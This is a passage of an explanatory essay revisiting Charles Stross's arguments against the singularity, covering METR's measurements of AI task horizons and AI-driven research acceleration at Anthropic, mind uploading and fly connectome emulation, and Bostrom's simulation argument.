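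From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). The pace has since picked up. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. Over a year, the two rates imply growth of

2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 times, and 2^(12/4) = 8 times

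In a year, an agent's five-hour horizon would grow to about 16 hours at the slower rate, or to 40 hours, a full working week, at the faster rate.

Even people who follow these figures closely have underestimated them. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, guessed that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model then had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already felt much too conservative, though she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

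The rate of growth is much better established than the horizons. In the version METR released in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but no variation of the analysis moved the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that inflates every horizon by the same factor cancels out when you compare one year with the next. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which the reanalysis couldn't check.

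*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updated the measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker where success depended on judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI still needs a human researcher if it can write all the code for an experiment but can't choose an experiment worth running.

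### Twice as fast at Anthropic

AI's growing ability to complete longer tasks doesn't show that AI is driving that growth, since people could be producing it by buying more chips. In 2026, METR investigated this question by having staff work at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interview about fifteen employees, and review internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. If the effects of the different causes multiply, AI's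 share of a doubling is a speedup of about 1.7 times (2^0.8).

METR's estimate has serious limits. It rests partly on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the scores are analysed. The result falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers. The evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, to avoid helping other AI developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

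Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. In the public version of its August risk report, the company described a significant boost to research from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) contrasts this with METR's calculation, based on the private version, that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

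In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A company selling shares has an interest in seeming fast, but it can also be sued over what it says in such a filing.

If METR is roughly right, Stross's forecast of no "AI-mediated exponential outburst" is already failing inside at least one company. It could still hold more widely if the speed-up levels off. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he had thought, but he is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating. For it to do so, better AI has to supply more research labour, the labour has to produce more research even when computing power is scarce, and the research has to yield better AI.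 Davidson thinks the first step looks much stronger than before. The second could still fail, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas.

Other forecasters are less cautious. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI to become so good at research in 2027 that a company would rather keep the AI than the best human team in the world. The most bullish of them had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. They admit they wrote quickly, and they start from METR's central estimate, so their forecast isn't independent support for that estimate.

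### An economy that grows by 3%

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will bring change slowly. They distinguish the invention of a method from the development of products that use it and the spread of those products through the economy. That spread can take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their factories around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to remain a tool under human control, which is close to Stross's idea of machines that serve people.

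Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published Ege Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* in the same year. Erdil doubted that AI could accelerate its own development very far through software alone, since research also needs computing power and data from experiments. METR's finding counts against the strictest version of this view, because the extra research labour has already produced a large speed-up. But computing power or experimental data could still become a bottleneck later.

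The growth figures still favour the sceptics. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast that the world economy would grow 3.3% that year, a pace at which output doubles in about 21 years. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue had almost tripled in a year. But *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026) put the company's annualised revenue at about $50 billion, roughly unchanged in two months and less than 0.05% of world output.

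These figures are consistent with METR's. AI research employs few people, is done mostly on computers and is run by companies keen to automate it, so a takeoff would probably show up there well before it reached hospitals or building sites. Slow growth in the rest of the economy is good evidence that an economic explosion hasn't happened yet, but only weak evidence against a later one.

### The "spamularity"

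Sam Altman said in July 2026 that we are already in the singularity. Stross, by contrast, wrote in *THOUGHT FOR THE DAY*, an undated social media post under the name cstross, that "the singularity has been cancelled". He said we are instead getting "wall to wall spam generators" built to convince gullible people that the generators are intelligent, and he called this the "spamularity".

Stross had coined the word "spamularity" by December 2010, six months before he published his three arguments against the singularity. Spammers were writing software to pass as human, and their opponents were writing software to catch it. Stross reasoned that this arms race might produce AI with a command of language, if such AI was possible at all. The linguist Mark Liberman objected in Language Log's *The case of the missing spamularity* that spam wasn't getting any better. Liberman had just received a batch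 of machine-written comments that began "my kinfolk is frank", and said that he would have given the program a C as student homework, "out of pity". He suspected that spammers earned more by sending more messages than by writing better ones.

Liberman was right about the spam of 2010. Language models later made fluent, personal messages almost free to write, so spammers no longer have to choose between quantity and quality. One of his readers came closest to predicting how this would happen, guessing that AI researchers would solve the problem before any spammer did. The models that can now write convincing spam are general-purpose models of the kind Anthropic uses to speed up its research, so the spamularity doesn't rule out a singularity.

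## Mind uploading and the simulation argument

Stross was less critical of uploading than of AI. He accepted that it might work one day, and his doubts were mostly about what would follow. He expected religious believers to fight it because it would disprove the immortal soul, and he thought copied minds would do badly without the bodies they evolved for. He also guessed that the body would be harder to copy than the mind.

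### Would uploading disprove the soul?

When readers asked how uploading refutes the soul, Stross set out two possibilities. If people have immortal souls, an upload is either a soulless copy, which believers would call killing, or a soul trapped in a box away from its creator, which they would call blasphemy. If instead a map of the brain's connections captures everything that matters about a person, nobody has a soul and the dead have ceased to exist. Believers would find that unbearable, for their relatives' sake as well as their own.

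Religious readers were unconvinced, and several described how doctrine could accommodate the new technology. One Christian suggested that the soul might belong to a person's consciousness and go wherever it goes. Another reader compared the brain to an aerial that picks up an immaterial soul, in which case the engineers would only have built a second aerial. A believer in immortal souls pointed out that Christians had discussed intelligent beings without souls for centuries. Another reader noted that some Christians don't believe in a naturally immortal soul and hope for resurrection instead.

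These readers have the stronger argument about logic. Suppose an upload wakes up, recognises its children and remembers its wedding. People who think the soul moved across would expect this, and so would people who think there was no soul to move. People who think the upload is an empty imitation can say that a good imitation would behave the same way. The upload's behaviour can't refute any of these views, because they all predict it.

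But a religious conflict requires only that many people believe uploading kills someone, and present methods give them grounds for that. To map a brain's individual connections, researchers fix it chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one, as Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) explain in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A healthy person who chose this would be choosing to die, whatever woke up afterwards. One of Stross's commenters thought that religion would object to people uploading themselves and then killing themselves, but noted that some countries already allowed assisted suicide and nobody was proposing a holy war against Switzerland. Uploading people only after a natural death would remove much of the objection.

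The Catholic Church has a different reason to object to uploading. *Antiqua et nova* (2025), the Vatican's note on AI and human intelligence, describes human beings as essentially embodied, with spirit and matter forming a single nature. On that view, copying a mind into a computer would leave part of the person behind. A Catholic could reject uploading for this reason without feeling that it threatened any doctrine, and the reason is surprisingly close to Stross's own view of bodies.

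*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies of public attitudes, with 952 participants in total. People who cared a lot about moral purity condemned uploading more, and science-fiction fans condemned it less. In one study, people who disapproved of suicide were more accepting of uploading, which counts against the theory that they would see it as a form of suicide. But the participants were reacting to a fictional story. There has been no real upload for religious movements to object to, so Stross's forecast of a holy war remains untested.

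### A diver among dolphins

Stross's post quotes at length from Moravec's "Pigs in Cyberspace" (1993). Moravec imagined a future in which most of the inhabited universe has become a computer network, where AIs live alongside uploaded people. The AIs handle the network's data directly, but a human mind needs a simulated body and software that turns each transaction into something it can see or touch. Moravec compared this mind to someone plodding in a deep-diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. The illusion uses computing power, so he expected many people to feel pressure to give up parts of it.

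Moravec described an economic handicap, but the molecular biologist Athena Andreadis, whose essay Futurismic excerpted during the 2011 dispute, thought the problem was medical. Large parts of the brain interpret signals from the body and its surroundings. She argued that without those signals the brain can misjudge to the point of hallucination, and she gave phantom limb pain as an example of the feedback going wrong.

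Some of Stross's critics answered that anyone able to simulate a brain could simulate a body for it. Andreadis had already objected that recreating a whole universe in virtual reality would be "god territory". But a brain receives only what arrives along its nerves and in its blood, so simulating a convincing body and a room or two might be enough to start with.

Stross concedes most of this. He says our love of the living world will drag uploads back to reality "or to simulations indistinguishable from it". If such a simulation would satisfy them, this love gives them no reason to leave the computer, and the only remaining question is how many resources the simulation would need.

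Moravec's handicap also applies only in the long run. As Hanson implied in his questions on Overcoming Bias, it doesn't determine which kind of mind comes first or how long uploads would remain dominant. Sailing ships carried most of the world's sea trade for centuries before steamships replaced them.

The interval could matter a great deal. If a company copied its best engineer 1,000 times and ran each copy at ten times human speed, it would get 10,000 years of engineering every year, even though no copy was cleverer than the original. An early commenter on Stross's post suggested that uploads might run much faster than real time. Stross replied that chips were already close to their physical limits, which is a reason to expect slower uploads but doesn't prevent a company from running many of them.

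Uploads also avoid Stross's main argument against AI. An upload would have laziness, moods and private motives from the start, even if its owner didn't want them, because it is a copy of someone who had them.

### As far as the fruit fly

Hanson asked whether brain emulation or other kinds of AI would come first, and it now looks fairly clear that the other kinds will. They write software and prove theorems without copying anyone's brain, while brain emulation has got about as far as the fruit fly.

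Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an *emulation*, which behaves like the original because it reproduces the same internal causes, from a *simulation*, which only has to produce the same outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would look for the memory itself or report that it wasn't there.

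Any emulation needs a connectome, a map of neurons and their connections, and so far researchers have complete ones only for very small animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Connectome | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten complete maps | Reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | About 160,000 | Near-complete maps of brain and nerve cord | Predict circuits for feeding and grooming; steer a simulated body towards smells |
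| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Scans of the whole brain, with proofreading under way | Reproduce some eye movements and responses to visual motion |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 0.2% of the brain | Run at the scale of the whole cortex, with inferred connections |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with only 104 neurons fully proofread | Test whether computers can handle the scale |

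In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published a map of a male fly's central nervous system, covering more than 166,000 neurons, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. Google Research described it as the largest brain map to date in *A connectomics milestone*. Another team mapped the joined brain and nerve cord of a female fly. Proofreading that map took 155 people a total of 38.6 person-years. It still lacks part of the visual system, and only 18% of its synapses have an identified cell on both sides, according to *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, published in Nature in 2026.

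In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a fly's behaviour this wiring could produce by itself. They turned the female fly's map into a network of 172,433 very simple model neurons and used it to control a simulated body. They didn't train the network, and they kept every setting from an earlier published model. One fixed rule converted smells and approaching objects into activity in the sensory neurons, and another converted activity in the leg motor neurons into walking.

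Twenty of these flies, each with different random inputs, walked through nine arenas containing 32 odour sources behind walls. On average they reached 95% of the sources. When the researchers shuffled the wiring, keeping each neuron's number of connections but changing its partners, the figure fell to 18%. It fell to 2% when the researchers replayed the original fly's leg commands with its senses switched off. So the flies needed both the real wiring and constant feedback from their surroundings.

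The model failed to reproduce two of the fly's responses until the researchers adjusted it. A living fly escapes danger by sending a signal to its jump muscles through an electrical synapse, a direct contact that lets current pass between cells. The map records only chemical synapses, so in the model the signal stopped there until the researchers added the missing link by hand. A single odour also activated 68% of the model's cells for learning about smells, compared with 5–10% in a real fly, and the activity continued after the odour had gone. To get a realistic response, the researchers had to cut the output of one class of neuron to 15% of what the map implied.

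The shuffled wiring is an important control because it is easy to make a model move like a fly without using a fly's wiring. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that connects a roundworm's connectome to a fly's body. A separate network learned by trial and error to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the model walked very much like a fly. This shows nothing about how either animal works, because the walking came from the trained network.

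Many of the fly brains that spread on social media after the male map came out, shown playing Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber, have the same problem. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined them and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The Beat Saber fly had learned one track and could not play others, because it barely used its visual input.

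Work on the mouse is at a much earlier stage. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, made after recording its activity while the mouse watched video clips. Scientists rarely get wiring and activity from the same animal. The whole brain is 500 times larger. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons) cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging it would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading another $7–21 billion. The proofreading works out at $100–300 per neuron, although AI has since made it much cheaper.

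Size alone is no longer a great obstacle to brain simulation. In 2025, researchers at the Allen Institute and the University of Electro-Communications used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that simulations the size of a monkey's brain seemed within reach. He stressed that this showed technical feasibility, and that being able to run a model on a supercomputer doesn't make it complete or accurate.

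### Was the body the hardest part?

Researchers now say they lack experimental data more than hardware or algorithms (*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025)). A connectome shows how many synapses connect two neurons, but not how strong the synapses are, how quickly they act or how the cells respond. Scientists can study a dead brain's structure for as long as they like, but they have to record its activity while the animal is alive. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell detail. Even in the roundworm, which has only 302 neurons, the best recordings cover about half.

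Stross therefore seems to have guessed wrong, at least so far, about which part would be hardest. Researchers can already download two open-source models of a fly's body, but they don't know the properties of most of the neurons that should control it. Stross was right that a brain needs its surroundings, as the flies without senses showed. The connection between nerves and body is also poorly understood, and a human body, with its hormones and gut, may prove far harder to model than a fly's.

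Stross made a better guess in the comments under his post, where he suspected that the physical layout of the brain's connections would have "gotchas" that affect consciousness in ways that were hard to foresee. The missing electrical synapse is that kind of surprise, though it affects jumping rather than consciousness.

In the 2011 email interview, Stross named two milestones for human-level AI. One was the household robot. The other was a good functional simulation of a human neuron, along with a working model of how the main parts of the brain and the nerves outside it operate together. Scientists can largely simulate a neuron's electrical behaviour over short periods. In *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, Eyal and colleagues (2018) built detailed models of single human cells from tissue removed during brain surgery. Simulating a neuron that learns, ages and responds to hormones is much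 harder, and nobody has a working model of the whole system.

Neurons are complicated enough to justify Stross's caution. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed model of one rat neuron. But the milestone is only a useful warning if engineers reach human-level AI by copying the brain. Today's AI developers took another route, so we have learned very little from the neuron simulation about how close they are to that goal.

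### Counting simulated people

Like uploading, the simulation argument in Bostrom's *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) assumes that a computer can run a conscious mind. In the rest of the argument, he compares the number of people with real histories to the number living in ancestor simulations.

Let f be the share of civilisations that both gain the power to run such simulations and use it, and let N be the average number that each of these civilisations runs. For every real history, there are then fN simulated ones on average. If each history contains about the same number of people, the share of all people who are simulated is

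fN / (fN + 1)

Suppose only one civilisation in 10,000 runs ancestor simulations, but each of these runs a million. Then f is 0.0001, fN is 100, and the simulated share is 100/101, or about 99%. If each runs only 1,000, fN is 0.1 and the share is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

Stross suspected that anyone able to run these simulations wouldn't be interested in ancestors as primitive as us, which is a reason to think f is small. Hanson agreed that only a tiny fraction of our distant descendants would want to simulate us, but replied that a tiny fraction of a vast number can still outnumber the humans who really lived. The example supports him. If each interested civilisation runs a million simulations, simulated people are a minority only if f is below one in a million. A general lack of interest is unlikely to push f that low, since many archaeologists study the Bronze Age even though most people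 today have no interest in its pottery.

However, Hanson's reply doesn't show that N is large, and if N is 1,000, the same f means we are probably real. Nobody knows N, because it depends on how much computing power future civilisations will have and how much of it they will use to simulate the past.

Stross mentions a stronger reason for f to be small. He asks whether simulating a genocide, with conscious victims, would itself be genocide. A civilisation that thought so might ban ancestor simulations, which would stop even people who wanted to run them. But the ban would have to work almost everywhere, because a few civilisations that ignored it could run enough simulations to outweigh all the rest.

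### What "unfalsifiable" rules out

A hypothesis is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. Stross is right that the bare statement "we are in a simulation" fails this test, because the simulators could arrange for us to see anything. Scientists have good reason to ignore a theory like that, since it can't guide an experiment.

But a statement can be impossible to check and still have a sensible probability. If 100 windowless rooms look identical from the inside and 99 of them are painted blue on the outside, someone who wakes up in one can't find out its colour but should still be about 99% confident that it is blue. Bostrom's argument has the same form. It concerns how likely you are to belong to a group when most people in your position do. One of Stross's readers mistakenly compared it to asking for the odds, out of billions of people, that you are really you, and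 concluding that you can't be.

The argument is weakest in that, unlike the number of rooms, the numbers of civilisations and simulations are unknown. It also needs simulated people to be conscious, since otherwise the simulations would contain no observers. Both points are open to evidence, so the argument can gain or lose support even if the hypothesis can't be refuted.

Some narrower versions of the hypothesis may be testable too. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect advanced civilisations, suggests looking for signs that states too hard to compute don't occur in nature. Ringel and Kovrizhin showed in 2017 that simulating a particular quantum effect on an ordinary computer would be exponentially difficult. If such effects occur freely in nature, that counts against a simulation on an ordinary computer, but not against one on a quantum computer.

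### Attempts to rule it out

*Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), by the astrophysicist Franco Vazza, uses the physical link between information and energy to estimate the energy needed to simulate the visible universe, the Earth, and a low-resolution Earth that would still match observations of high-energy neutrinos. Vazza found all three simulations impossible for a civilisation in a universe with physics like ours.

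Bostrom had assumed a simulation that needs much less computation. His simulators have to reproduce people's minds in full, but need to fill in the rest of the world only where somebody looks. He estimated that simulating all human thought in history would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, and thought that a computer the size of a planet could do 10⁴² per second. At that speed, even the higher figure takes a millionth of a second. Vazza uses neutrinos to argue that we could detect a crude simulation, but the simulators might only need to supply believable readings from the detectors.

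Vazza allows that a universe with very different physics could simulate ours. The simulation hypothesis therefore remains possible, but this does little to support Bostrom's argument, which is about what civilisations like ours will be able to do.

Mir Faizal and colleagues went further in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025). They started from results in logic, such as Gödel's theorem, which show that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths it cannot prove. They argued that a full description of reality must contain truths that no algorithm can reach, so no computer could reproduce it, and concluded that the simulation hypothesis is "logically impossible rather than merely implausible".

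*Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies convincingly that limits on what anyone can prove about a system are not limits on what a computer can run. In the Game of Life, for example, a grid of cells switches on and off according to a few simple rules. No algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out, yet any laptop can run the game one step at a time. To rule out a simulation, Faizal and colleagues would have to show that nature solves an uncomputable problem in getting from one moment to the next, and nobody has found a physical process that does.

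In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, David Wolpert (2025) assumed the opposite, that a computer can in principle carry out every physical process. He proved that it is then mathematically possible for us to be in a simulation that we ourselves are running. His proof gives no reason to think that anyone has built such a computer.

### Little bearing on a singularity

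None of this obviously makes a singularity more or less likely. People in a simulation could build superintelligent AI or fail to, just as people outside one could, and the result would look the same to them. Stross may have included the argument because people who discussed the singularity in 2011 often discussed simulations too.

A takeoff would, however, bear weakly on the simulation argument. A civilisation that went through one would probably gain enough computing power to run ancestor simulations, if they are possible. If that happened to us, it would be evidence against the first of Bostrom's three options, that almost no civilisations get that far, and we would have more reason to wonder whether we were in a simulation.
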